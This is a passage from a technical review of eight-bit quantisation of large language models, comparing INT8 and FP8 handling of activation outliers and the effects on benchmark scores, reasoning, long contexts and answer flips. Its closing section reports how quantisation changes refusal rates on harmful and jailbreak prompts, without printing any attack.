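| Largest activation before | 64 | 1 |
| Largest weight before | 0.25 | 0.25 |
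| Factor $s_i$ | 16 | 2 |
| Largest activation after | 4 | 0.5 |
| Largest weight after | 4 | 0.5 |

For example, suppose a token has activations of 63.5 and 0.896, and both weights are 0.25. The original product is 63.5 × 0.25 + 0.896 × 0.25 = 16.099. Smoothing divides the activations by 16 and 2 and multiplies their weights by the same factors, so the product is unchanged at 3.96875 × 4 + 0.448 × 0.5 = 16.099. The token's scale, however, falls from 0.5 to about 0.031. Without smoothing, INT8 rounds 0.896 to 1.0, an error of 12%. With smoothing, it rounds 0.448 to 0.4375, which is 0.875 in the original units, an error of about 2%.

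Smoothing makes the weights harder to quantise. It lowered the ratio between the largest activations in the outlier and ordinary dimensions from 64 to 8, but raised the same ratio for the weights from 1 to 8. Weights can usually tolerate this up to a point because they were evenly distributed to begin with. When Xiao and colleagues moved all of the difficulty into the weights (α = 1), accuracy dropped sharply, and moving it all into the activations also failed. An α of 0.5 worked for the OPT and BLOOM models, while GLM-130B, where about 30% of the activations were outliers, needed 0.75.

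The factors come from calibration on 512 random sentences. They work on other text only because the values in an outlier dimension stay roughly the same size from one token to the next. Xiao and colleagues report negligible accuracy loss on models including OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, and speeds up to 1.56 times that of FP16.

Later methods often use a rotation instead, which relies on the same kind of algebra. The software multiplies the activations by a matrix $R$ and the weights by its transpose, and the two cancel in the product. A Hadamard rotation of size 32 replaces each group of 32 activations with 32 sums and differences of them, divided by √32. An outlier of 63.5 then contributes about 11.2 to each of 32 numbers, so it no longer makes one number much larger than the others.

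### Why weight-only formats mostly avoid the problem

The outliers are in the activations, which weight-only formats such as llama.cpp's Q8_0 leave in 16 bits. In the example vector, 63.5 and 0.057 would both keep their 16-bit values. Some of llama.cpp's fast routines also round the activations, but they do so in blocks of 32, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the other 31 values in its block.

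Outliers still have an indirect effect, because the model multiplies them by weights that contain small errors. If eight-bit rounding changes a typical weight of 0.02 by 0.6%, or 0.00012, multiplying by an outlier of 63.5 turns that change into an error of 0.008 in the output. An ordinary product, such as 0.896 × 0.02, is about 0.018, so the error is noticeable, but it is one term in a sum of thousands. With four-bit weights and a 10% error, the same outlier would produce an error of 0.127, about seven times as large as the ordinary product.

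This matches what Lee, Jin and colleagues (2023) found in *OWQ* with three- to four-bit weights. Most of the error in a layer's output came from the few weight columns that multiply outlier activations. They kept those columns in 16 bits, which took about 0.3% more storage, and the resulting 3.1-bit models performed about as well as 4-bit models made with an established method. At eight bits, the errors are probably too small for this step to make much difference.

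### How FP8 copes, and how it compares with INT8

FP8 handles outliers well because its steps grow with the size of the number. With 63.5 in the vector, the scale for E4M3 is 63.5/448, or about 0.142. The small numbers survive:

| Original | Recovered from INT8 | Recovered from E4M3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.423 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| −1.27 | −1.5 | −1.276 |
| 0.057 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| 0.896 | 1.0 | 0.921 |
| 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |

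In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues expected FP8 to perform better than INT8, but no graphics card supported FP8 yet. The comparison by Micikevicius and colleagues seemed to confirm that expectation, but it used one scale for each activation tensor, and the result changes when fewer numbers share a scale.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, worked out where the change happens. They describe a set of numbers by its crest factor κ, the largest magnitude divided by the root-mean-square size. For INT8, the relative error is roughly

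$$\frac{\rho\,\kappa}{127\sqrt{12}}$$

where ρ is 1 for an exact scale. The formats they compared give every 32 numbers a shared scale, which must be a power of two and can therefore be up to twice as large as necessary. The researchers used ρ = 1.5 as a typical value. INT8's error grows in proportion to κ, whereas the error of FP8 stays at about 2.6% over a wide range. The two are equal at κ = 7.55, and below that INT8 is more accurate.

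They then measured crest factors in Llama-3.1-8B for weights, activations and the gradients used in training. When whole rows shared a scale, the median was 6.2, a quarter of the tensors were above 12, and the highest reached 60. With these shared scales, INT8 would be more accurate for more than half of the tensors but very inaccurate for the worst ones. In blocks of 32, the highest crest factor was 4.26. The maximum possible for a block of that size is √32, or about 5.7, which occurs when one number is nonzero and all the others are zero. The formula therefore gives INT8 the smaller error in any block of 32.

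The measured errors fit the theory. Averaged over all the tensors, block INT8 had a relative error of about 1.0%, against 2.7% for block FP8. That measure mostly reflects large numbers, though, so it would change little if an outlier's small neighbours were lost. A second test by Chen and colleagues is therefore more convincing. They quantised 12 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and compared their next-token probabilities with those of the BF16 originals. INT8 stayed closer to the original than FP8 in all 12.

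The result doesn't apply to every eight-bit file. A build with one INT8 scale per token still needs a way to handle outliers, and FP8 may be the safer choice. Chip support also favours FP8, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have the floating-point block formats built in. The researchers estimate that block INT8 circuits would use 37% less energy than FP8 ones, and the paper is partly an argument that chip designers should reconsider their preference for floating point.

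### Does size cause outliers, or training?

Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier features spread abruptly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%. The claim that large models develop outliers at about 6.7 billion parameters became common.

The evidence for such a sharp threshold is weaker than it looks, because the 6B and 6.7B models differed in more than size. The 6B model was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7B model came from Meta. Meta's nearest smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters. When the researchers plotted outliers against perplexity instead of size, the increase was smooth. They concluded that size was only one of several factors, and suggested that the amount and quality of training data might also matter.

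In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6B models from scratch at the AI company Cohere, keeping the architecture fixed and changing one or two training settings at a time. They then rounded weights and activations to INT8 with vector-wise scales and no special treatment of outliers. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made models easier to quantise. Average performance on eight tests fell by 0.09% with weight decay set to 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001. Limiting the size of each training update also helped, but more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, made models harder to quantise.

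Eight-bit rounding also harmed models trained in FP16 more than models trained in BF16. In the layer the paper examines most closely, the rounding error of the activations was 6.9 times as large for FP16. This could explain why BLOOM-176B, trained in BF16, is much easier to quantise than OPT-175B, trained in FP16.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 52B model using the best settings. On three of the tests it lost 0.01% after quantisation, whereas OPT-66B lost about 42%. For all eight tests, the paper gives inconsistent figures, from a loss of 0.26% to a gain of 0.08%, but all are tiny. A model with far more than 6.7 billion parameters can evidently tolerate simple rounding.

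The controlled runs show that collapse isn't inevitable, but they don't fully explain why OPT collapsed. Their worst settings lowered the 6B models' performance by only a percent or two, far less than OPT's 42%, and OPT differs from Cohere's models in many other ways. Size also remains part of the explanation. The researchers began with 410-million-parameter models and moved to 6B because the small ones barely degraded under any setting. Most likely, larger models are more vulnerable, and training determines how much of that vulnerability shows.

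The same experiments cast doubt on using the number of outlier features to predict the loss from quantisation. The threshold of 6.0 was too high to find any outlier features in Cohere's models, and adjusted counts, tried after correspondence with Dettmers's team, did not clearly track the loss.

Architecture, which Ahmadian and colleagues did not test, also seems to affect outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a redesigned layer that kept outliers small in a 7B model. The model's training loss matched that of the standard design, so at least at this size, a model can predict text well without large outliers.

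### Massive activations

Some activations are larger still. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. Only about four values per text were this extreme, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

Massive activations are different from outlier features, which affect most tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, by roughly the definition that Dettmers and colleagues used, so the limit of seven dimensions evidently holds only for the older models. None of these features coincides with a dimension that contains massive activations. With one scale per token, a massive activation makes the rounding coarse for a handful of tokens, while an outlier feature does so for nearly all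 of them. With one scale for a whole tensor, either can affect every token.

Sun and colleagues also tested what the massive activations do by changing the four values in LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages over other texts had almost no effect. The model therefore depends on these values, but they work as constants and carry hardly any information about the text. Their main effect is to draw attention to the tokens that hold them. When the researchers trained models with explicit constants built into the attention mechanism, massive activations did not develop.

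This suggests that one reason for the extreme values, largely unrelated to model size, is that the standard attention design gives a model no simpler way to store a constant. In a trained model, the extreme values appear suddenly, after a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one dimension in the input of one feed-forward block. When the value in that dimension passes a threshold, the block's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

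Massive activations can cause overflow even without eight-bit rounding. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceeded the largest number that FP16 can hold, so the calculation returned infinity. BF16's wider range avoids the overflow. An FP16 copy of such a model, used as the reference for an eight-bit build, could therefore fail even when the eight-bit build works.

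## Do eight-bit models keep their capabilities?

A 13-billion-parameter model quantised with LLM.int8() had the same perplexity as the unquantised original. But perplexity averages over every next token in a text, so it could stay the same while the model gets worse at arithmetic or at finding one fact in a long document. On ordinary capability tests run later, FP8 builds mostly average within about half a point of the 16-bit original, and carefully made INT8 builds within about a point. Larger losses occur only in particular combinations of model, method and task, and some are hard to tell from noise.

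### FP8 and INT8 on Llama 3.1

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) report the broadest comparison, with more than 500,000 evaluations. They made an FP8 and an INT8 build of each of the chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All six builds are W8A8, with one scale per output for the weights and one per token for the activations.

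The FP8 builds use plain rounding to the nearest value. The INT8 builds needed a more careful method, so the researchers rounded their weights with GPTQ, which uses sample text to adjust the weights it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for earlier rounding errors. At 70B they also added SmoothQuant, because accuracy dropped noticeably without it.

In the table, V1 and V2 are average scores on two different sets of academic tests. The V2 tests are harder, and their scores are rescaled so that guessing earns zero. Arena-Hard is a win rate on 500 difficult chat prompts, judged by another language model. HumanEval tests coding, and RULER tests how well a model handles texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

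| Model | Format | V1 | V2 | Arena-Hard | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BF16 | 74.1 | 27.6 | 25.8 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | FP8 | 73.6 | 27.9 | 26.8 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | INT8 | 74.3 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| 70B | BF16 | 84.4 | 41.7 | 57.0 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| | FP8 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 57.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| | INT8 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 57.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| 405B | BF16 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 86.8 | – |
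| | FP8 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 66.9 | 87.0 | – |
| | INT8 | 86.2 | 47.9 | 64.6 | 86.9 | – |

The FP8 scores in the table are at most about half a point below the original. INT8 matches BF16 in the 8B model but loses around a point on V2 in the two larger models. The V2 result is the fairer test of INT8, because the researchers tuned their quantisation settings on V1.

INT8 models lost more on hard maths problems than their average scores suggest. On the hardest level of a competition maths test, part of V2, INT8 lowered the 70B model's score from 26.1 to 23.9 and the 405B model's from 38.9 to 35.8, a loss of about 8% for each. With FP8, the models scored 28.0 and 38.8 on the same problems. Kurtić and colleagues report that INT8 kept at least 97.8% of the original score on every task they counted, but they counted only tasks on which the 16-bit model scored above 40, which excludes these maths results.

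An INT8 model's performance also depends heavily on who quantises it. An earlier study found that INT8 scored about 10 points below FP8 on V2 for the 405B model. Kurtić and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7 points with their own build and attribute the earlier result to poor tuning. Both builds were W8A8 INT8 copies of the same model, so someone who downloads an INT8 file can't assume it will perform as well as the best published one.

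### Long chains of reasoning

Rounding might do more harm when a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because each slightly wrong step feeds into the next. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) on the R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They stored weights, activations and the key-value cache in INT8 and tried three methods for handling outliers: SmoothQuant, QuaRot (which uses Hadamard rotations) and FlatQuant (which learns its transformations). The table gives the change in the Qwen-based models' average accuracy over five tests of maths, science and coding.

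| Model | BF16 average | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −4.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 7B | 63.3 | −1.3 | not run | +0.9 |
| 14B | 71.9 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| 32B | 74.5 | −1.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Liu and colleagues call eight-bit quantisation lossless because the best method at each model size loses less than a point. That standard is a little generous, since the best of three noisy scores will often be high by chance. Still, the average change over all eleven builds is only −0.5 points, or −0.1 without SmoothQuant's result on the smallest model.

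The individual scores are noisy. They correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that the researchers ran each test once. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the 32B model scored 65.2% in BF16 and 70.7% with QuaRot. Quantisation is unlikely to have made the model better at science, so this gain is probably noise.

Kurtić and colleagues reduced this noise by collecting 20 answers to every question. They ran six R1-Distill models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three tests. The FP8 builds kept between 99.0% and 101.0% of the BF16 average. The INT8 builds kept between 99.4% and 100.7%, except for the 1.5B model, which kept 96.9%. On that model's hardest test, the 2024 AIME maths competition, INT8 lowered the score from 30.1 to 26.7, while FP8 scored 29.8. This gap might be partly due to chance, since AIME scores had a spread of 4 to 9 points. But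 both studies found their largest INT8 loss on the same small model, so small reasoning models are worth checking separately in INT8.

Liu and colleagues also warn that quantisation hurts more on harder problems and on models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Their examples come from lower precision. With weights, activations and cache all in four bits, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME problems, 1.4 on a mixed maths test and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. With FlatQuant at eight bits, the same model's scores on the same three tests changed by +0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, which does not show that pattern. The eight-bit models also did not write longer chains of reasoning, which would have cancelled some of the gain in speed.

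### Long documents

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) provides the main results for weight-only eight-bit builds. It compares BF16 versions of two Llama 3.1 and three Qwen 2.5 models with FP8 builds (W8A8), INT8 builds made with GPTQ (W8A16) and three kinds of four-bit build. The models had to find facts planted in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, check claims about whole novels, write biographies, and write stories that met a list of constraints.

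Eight-bit models lost less than 1% on average. The paper's introduction gives losses of 0.2% for FP8 and 0.8% for weight-only INT8, but its results section swaps the two figures. Neither format differed significantly from BF16 on the retrieval, novel or biography tests. NF4 models lost 6.9% on average, and the NF4 version of Llama-3.1-70B lost 59% on one retrieval test.

One of the two exceptions at eight bits was on NoCHA, a test about novels, where weight-only INT8 lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 11.1 points. NoCHA has 723 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and a model must judge both correctly to get credit. The drop therefore amounts to about 80 pairs, which is too many to attribute to chance. The same quantised model showed no similar decline on the retrieval tests. In theory, weight-only rounding should do the least damage of the eight-bit options, but Mekala and colleagues don't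 explain why it did so badly on NoCHA.

The loss on story writing was smaller but statistically significant. FP8 builds met 1.8% fewer of the constraints on average, and the decline was larger for longer lists (up to 39 constraints). Weight-only INT8 lost 0.3%. Mekala and colleagues found the FP8 result unexpected, and the comparison by Kurtić and colleagues gives it little support. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, their FP8 builds changed by −0.6, +1.2 and −0.9 points at the three sizes. FP8 might have a slight weakness with many simultaneous instructions, but only one study has found the effect, and it used a language model to judge the stories.

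Quantising the key-value cache can also reduce accuracy on long texts. According to *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), an eight-bit cache noticeably reduced the accuracy of LongChat models on long inputs, while Vicuna and ChatGLM models lost almost none. These models are old now, but if an eight-bit model fails on long documents, a user can still try a 16-bit cache before assuming the weights are the cause.

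### Languages other than English

Most of these tests are in English, and Kurtić and colleagues say they did not explore multilingual tasks. In 2024 Marchisio and colleagues observed that quantised models got worse in languages with non-Latin scripts. Mekala and colleagues followed this up with a retrieval test in 26 languages, using 50 examples for each combination of language, task and text length.

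The languages fell into three groups: English, other languages with plenty of online text, and four languages with little (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). Eight-bit quantisation changed accuracy by between −1.3% and +1.9% across these groups. With NF4, a four-bit format, accuracy fell by 14% in the non-English languages with plenty of text and by 8.4% in the four with little. The worst four-bit loss in English was 4.6%.

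The results did not confirm a general disadvantage for non-Latin scripts. Four-bit GPTQ models did slightly worse on these scripts, but NF4 models did worse on Latin ones. The eight-bit result is reassuring but limited, because finding a planted sentence in Tamil is much easier than writing good Tamil. A model could lose some fluency and still pass this test.

### A developer's figures from 2026

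The models above date from 2024 and early 2025. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of a newer, much larger model called Beam. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token. The FP8 version rounds the weights and activations of the attention and feed-forward layers, along with the key-value cache, and shrinks the files from 934 to 469 GiB. The four-bit version, in the NVFP4 format, rounds only the experts.

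Reflection reports that FP8 recovers 99.93% of the median benchmark score and NVFP4 98.98%. The company ran these tests itself, on its own model and builds. It warns that some scores shift by 1 to 2 points between runs, especially on small tests and long agentic ones, where the model works through many steps with tools.

| | Mean change from BF16 | Benchmarks higher | Benchmarks lower |
|---|---|---|---|
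| FP8 | +0.03 points | 9 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| NVFP4 | −0.45 points | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

The counts of higher and lower scores are more informative than the percentages. With FP8, scores rose on about half the benchmarks and fell on about half, as expected if FP8 made no difference. With NVFP4, the split was 16 to 4. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 85 tries, so the four-bit loss is probably real, though small.

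The second decimal in "99.93%" means very little. If each score had a random error of 1.5 points, the mean change over 22 benchmarks would be uncertain by about 0.45 points. These results are consistent with an FP8 build that is exactly as good as the original or one that is half a point worse.

### Long agentic tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a small increase in the error rate per step could cause many more tasks to fail. Beam's 22 benchmarks include some agentic ones, but the published averages combine them with the other benchmarks. Separate results for eight-bit agents are scarce.

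*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tests agents on reproducing known security flaws in software, with 30 runs for each model. In five comparisons, three with FP8 builds of Qwen models and two with four-bit builds, the quantised models succeeded in 17, 19, 18, 15 and 21 runs, compared with 18, 18, 14, 14 and 21 for their BF16 originals. These results show no sign of harm, but with 30 runs the standard error of a single success rate is about 9 percentage points, so only a very large loss would have been visible.

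The BF16 and FP8 versions of Qwen 3.8 27B each solved 21 runs, but the FP8 model solved four fewer on the easier tasks and four more on the hard ones. At least two of those four gains came from speed. Each run had a time limit, and the FP8 model generated 41.5 tokens per second, compared with 23.3 for the BF16 model. Two of its successful runs used more than 180,000 tokens, which would have taken the BF16 model over two hours and exceeded the limit. An eight-bit agent can therefore beat the original on a timed task just by being faster, and this speed advantage could mask a real loss in quality.

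*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes a larger experiment on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests in retail and telecoms. The researchers ran each area's 114 tasks four times at each precision. They used official FP8-style files, whose settings call for eight-bit activations, but ran them on NVIDIA A100 cards. The A100 has no FP8 arithmetic, so the software ran the files as weight-only (W8A16) builds, and the results don't show the effect of rounding the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of quantised coding agents, covers BF16 and four-bit builds but not eight-bit ones.

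### An apparent exception: Mistral-7B

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied how steering works in quantised models. They also report how well four models did on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with steering switched off. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | FP16 | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
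| Gemma-2-9B | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.545 | 0.480 | 0.365 |
| Mistral-7B, second collection | 0.544 | 0.498 | 0.351 |

The paper calls its INT8 builds weight-only, but they come from bitsandbytes, so they probably use LLM.int8() and round the activations too.

Three of the models barely change in INT8, but Mistral-7B loses 6.5 points, and 4.6 points in a second collection with freshly drawn problems. Could this be noise? Each figure is the mean of five samples of 200 problems, or 1,000 answers. For accuracies near 50%, the difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 2.2 points:

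$$\sqrt{\frac{0.545 \times 0.455}{1000} + \frac{0.480 \times 0.520}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The drops are then 2.9 and 2.1 standard errors. Pooling the two collections gives a drop of about 5.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, or 3.5 standard errors, which would be strong evidence.

But this calculation counts every answer as new information. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 problems, so ten samples of 200 must contain many repeats. A repeated problem adds almost nothing, because the model always picked its most likely next token and would usually give the same answer. If the samples were random draws from that set, they hold about as much information as 850 separate problems, which lowers the result to 2.3 standard errors. Mistral was also singled out after the researchers had looked at four models, and luck alone would produce a gap this large in at least one of four a little under 10%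 of the time.

Mistral's drop at INT8 is still probably real, for two reasons. The FP16 and INT8 models seem to have answered the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise than the formula implies. NF4 also lowers Mistral's score, by much more, as one would expect if this model were unusually sensitive to rounding. The size of the INT8 drop is very uncertain, and on the cautious estimate it could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

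The INT8 model's lower score might not reflect a loss of mathematical ability. The test cut replies off at 512 tokens and counted unfinished or unreadable answers as wrong, so a model whose replies ran past the limit more often would also score lower. The second collection can't settle this, because it used the same test and the same quantisation software.

### Are models trained on more data harder to quantise?

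Some models may be more sensitive to rounding than others because they were trained on more text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that post-training quantisation degrades a model more as its training data grows, and less as its size grows. The proposed explanation is that longer training stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. They also predicted that at low precision, extra training data would eventually make the quantised model worse.

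In their formula, however, the loss also falls exponentially as bits are added, so an effect that matters at three or four bits could be negligible at eight. They fitted it to models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, far below current practice.

The Llama 3.1 results allow a rough check. Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 8B model saw some 50 times as much text per parameter as the 405B model. By this theory it should suffer most. The table gives the changes from BF16 that Kurtić and colleagues measured, first on V1 and then on V2:

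| Model | Training tokens per parameter | FP8 | INT8 | Four-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | about 1,900 | −0.5, +0.3 | +0.2, +0.4 | −1.0, −1.1 |
| 70B | about 210 | −0.2, 0.0 | −0.1, −1.2 | −0.4, −1.1 |
| 405B | about 37 | +0.1, 0.0 | −0.6, −0.8 | 0.0, −0.5 |

The four-bit column roughly follows the prediction, although small models might be fragile for other reasons. The eight-bit columns don't follow it, since INT8 did best on the model with the most data per parameter and FP8 shows no clear trend. Beam fits too. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 47 per parameter, and found no measurable FP8 loss.

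There is no sign yet that training a model on a lot of data per parameter makes eight-bit rounding harmful. The Llama models differ in size as well as in data per parameter, so a proper test would quantise copies of one model saved at different points in its training. It is also unclear whether heavy training explains Mistral-7B's results, because Mistral has not published how much text it used.

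### What average scores can hide

While preparing Llama 3.1 405B to run in FP8, Meta's engineers found that the model occasionally produced corrupted replies even though its benchmark scores stayed strong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the fault to unpredictable tokens such as dates, which could produce very large activations and cause many smaller values to round to zero.

The engineers set an upper limit on the scale and kept the attention layers and the first and last layers in 16 bits. They then checked the result with a reward model, which is trained to rate replies roughly as people would, rather than relying on benchmarks. They used it to score 100,000 replies generated with the FP8 and BF16 versions, and the two distributions of scores were almost the same. Kurtić and colleagues mention that people were sceptical of the quantised 405B model at first, but that votes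 in a public chat comparison later showed it to be nearly as good as the original.

Benchmarks miss this kind of fault because they have too few questions. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is gibberish. A test with 500 questions would have about a 40% chance of containing any such reply, and each one would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. A set of 100,000 replies would contain about 100 of them, grouped at the bottom of the reward scores, where an engineer could find and read them. They would barely change the average reward, so it matters that Meta compared whole distributions.

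This also limits what we can conclude from good FP8 results elsewhere. The 405B build that Kurtić and colleagues tested has its attention layers in FP8 as well. Its scores match BF16 almost exactly, but Meta's scores did too before the engineers fixed the fault.

When Reflection chose between four recipes for making Beam's four-bit version, individual benchmark scores differed by up to 3.2 points, but no recipe was consistently ahead. The company instead compared each version's next-token probabilities with those of the BF16 model on 2.1 million tokens of text not used for calibration. This separated the recipes more reliably than single benchmark runs because it gives a measurement for every token, rather than just a right or wrong answer for each question.

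*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* argues that a quantised agent can make more errors during a task than the unquantised version and still get the same benchmark score. The experiment allowed up to ten errors per conversation, so an agent that sent a faulty command could often try again and complete the task. It would then score the same as an agent that got the command right the first time, though the difference might matter a good deal to a company using the agent for real customers.

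## Does an eight-bit model give the same answers?

An eight-bit build can keep the original's score and still answer many questions differently. Suppose that a 16-bit model and its eight-bit build answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Eight-bit right | Eight-bit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| 16-bit wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A model and its eight-bit version can both score 70% on a 1,000-question test even if each gets 50 questions right that the other gets wrong. Each of these 100 differences is a flip, so the flip rate is 10%. The shift, or net change in score, is zero because the flips in each direction cancel.

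*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts the relation in a formula. If $V$ of $N$ items flip, and a share $f$ of those flips go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

When $f$ is one half, the shift is zero however many items flip. The flip rate only limits how large the shift can be. If 10% of items flip, the score could change by anything from −10 to +10 points.

Researchers measuring how often a model refuses need to know the shift in its refusal rate. If they want to use the eight-bit copy to study an interesting reply from the 16-bit model, they need the flip rate instead.

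### Flips on standard tests

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of how far a compressed language model departs from its original. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. The table gives the change in accuracy and the flip rate, both in percentage points, for three eight-bit methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

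| Chat model | LLM.int8() | GPTQ, weight-only | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | −0.30, 4.15 flips | +0.08, 0.60 flips | −2.36, 13.62 flips |
| Llama2-13B | −0.10, 3.35 flips | +0.07, 0.43 flips | −1.34, 8.65 flips |
| Llama2-70B | −0.55, 3.32 flips | −0.01, 0.26 flips | −0.24, 3.73 flips |
| Yi-6B | 0.00, 3.62 flips | +0.15, 1.40 flips | – |
| Yi-34B | +0.05, 2.51 flips | +0.03, 1.05 flips | – |

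The weight-only builds flipped far fewer answers than the two kinds that also round activations. Four-bit builds of the same models flipped between 4% and 11% of answers, so at 7B and 13B the SmoothQuant builds were no closer to the originals than some four-bit builds were.

Surprisingly many wrong answers become right, given that rounding adds no knowledge and a wrong answer that changes at random to one of the three other options has only a one in three chance of being right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to models' lower confidence in their wrong answers. For Llama2-70B, the best option led the second best by 0.76 in probability when the model was right, and by 0.43 when it was wrong. LLM.int8() changed 3.0% of the right answers and 7.2% of the wrong ones.

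Out of 1,000 questions, Llama2-70B got about 632 right and 368 wrong in 16 bits. In eight bits, about 19 of the right answers became wrong, and 27 of the wrong answers changed. About 14 of those 27 became right. That is half, rather than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right answer was often the model's second choice. The net loss is about five questions.

Flips are more common when the model has to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, LLM.int8() changed the accuracy of three large models by at most 0.7 percentage points, yet 12% to 14% of their answers flipped. On TriviaQA, where the questions are easier and the replies short, about 2% of answers flipped.

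Dutta and colleagues also argue that models with more flips write worse. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama2-70B fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with LLM.int8(), and the researchers read its replies and judged them significantly worse. This evidence is weaker than the flip counts. The weight-only build also lost 0.21 despite having hardly any flips, and Llama2-13B gained 0.35 with SmoothQuant, which had flipped 8.65% of its MMLU answers, so grades on 80 questions evidently vary by a few tenths for reasons other than flips. The ten replies that the paper discusses were chosen from about thirty with similar faults, and this selection would miss replies that had improved.

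### Whole replies

Kaya compared complete replies from three small chat models. The eight-bit builds used mlx-lm's weight-only format. Each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. This pushes a model towards the boundary between complying and refusing, where the effect of a small change in the weights should be easiest to see. The models always chose the most likely next token and stopped after at most 128 tokens. Another language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

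Rerunning two of the 16-bit models on 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the differences in the table. The flip counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in prediction error (nats per token) | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.002 |
| Replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
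| Judged labels that flipped | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Flips towards compliance / away from it | 29 / 25 | 25 / 32 | 5 / 12 |
| Shift in the rate of compliance (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The eight-bit models predicted a reference text as well as the original models, but most of their replies were worded differently. Most of the reworded replies still got the same label. Label changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out, and the 95% interval for each net shift includes zero.

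How often a model's wording changes is a poor predictor of how often the labels on its replies flip. Qwen3-4B had the fewest identical replies but also the fewest flips, probably because it rarely complied (10.5% of the time at 16-bit precision, compared with 30.6% for Llama-3.2-3B) and so had fewer replies near the boundary between labels.

The judge probably accounts for some of the flips. In a check of the 16-bit and four-bit builds, its labels matched human labels on 78% to 90% of replies. Many of the disagreements were over replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. A slight difference in wording could change the label on such a reply even if the model's behaviour was essentially the same.

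Kaya found one possible shift in behaviour at eight bits. In a second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusal, and began their replies themselves. In llama.cpp, the eight-bit (Q8_0) build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.8 percentage points less often than the 16-bit model (95% interval −5.0 to −0.5, p = 0.027). This was one of four comparisons made with llama.cpp, and if no build had any effect, at least one of the four would give a p-value this low about 10% of the time. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.11.

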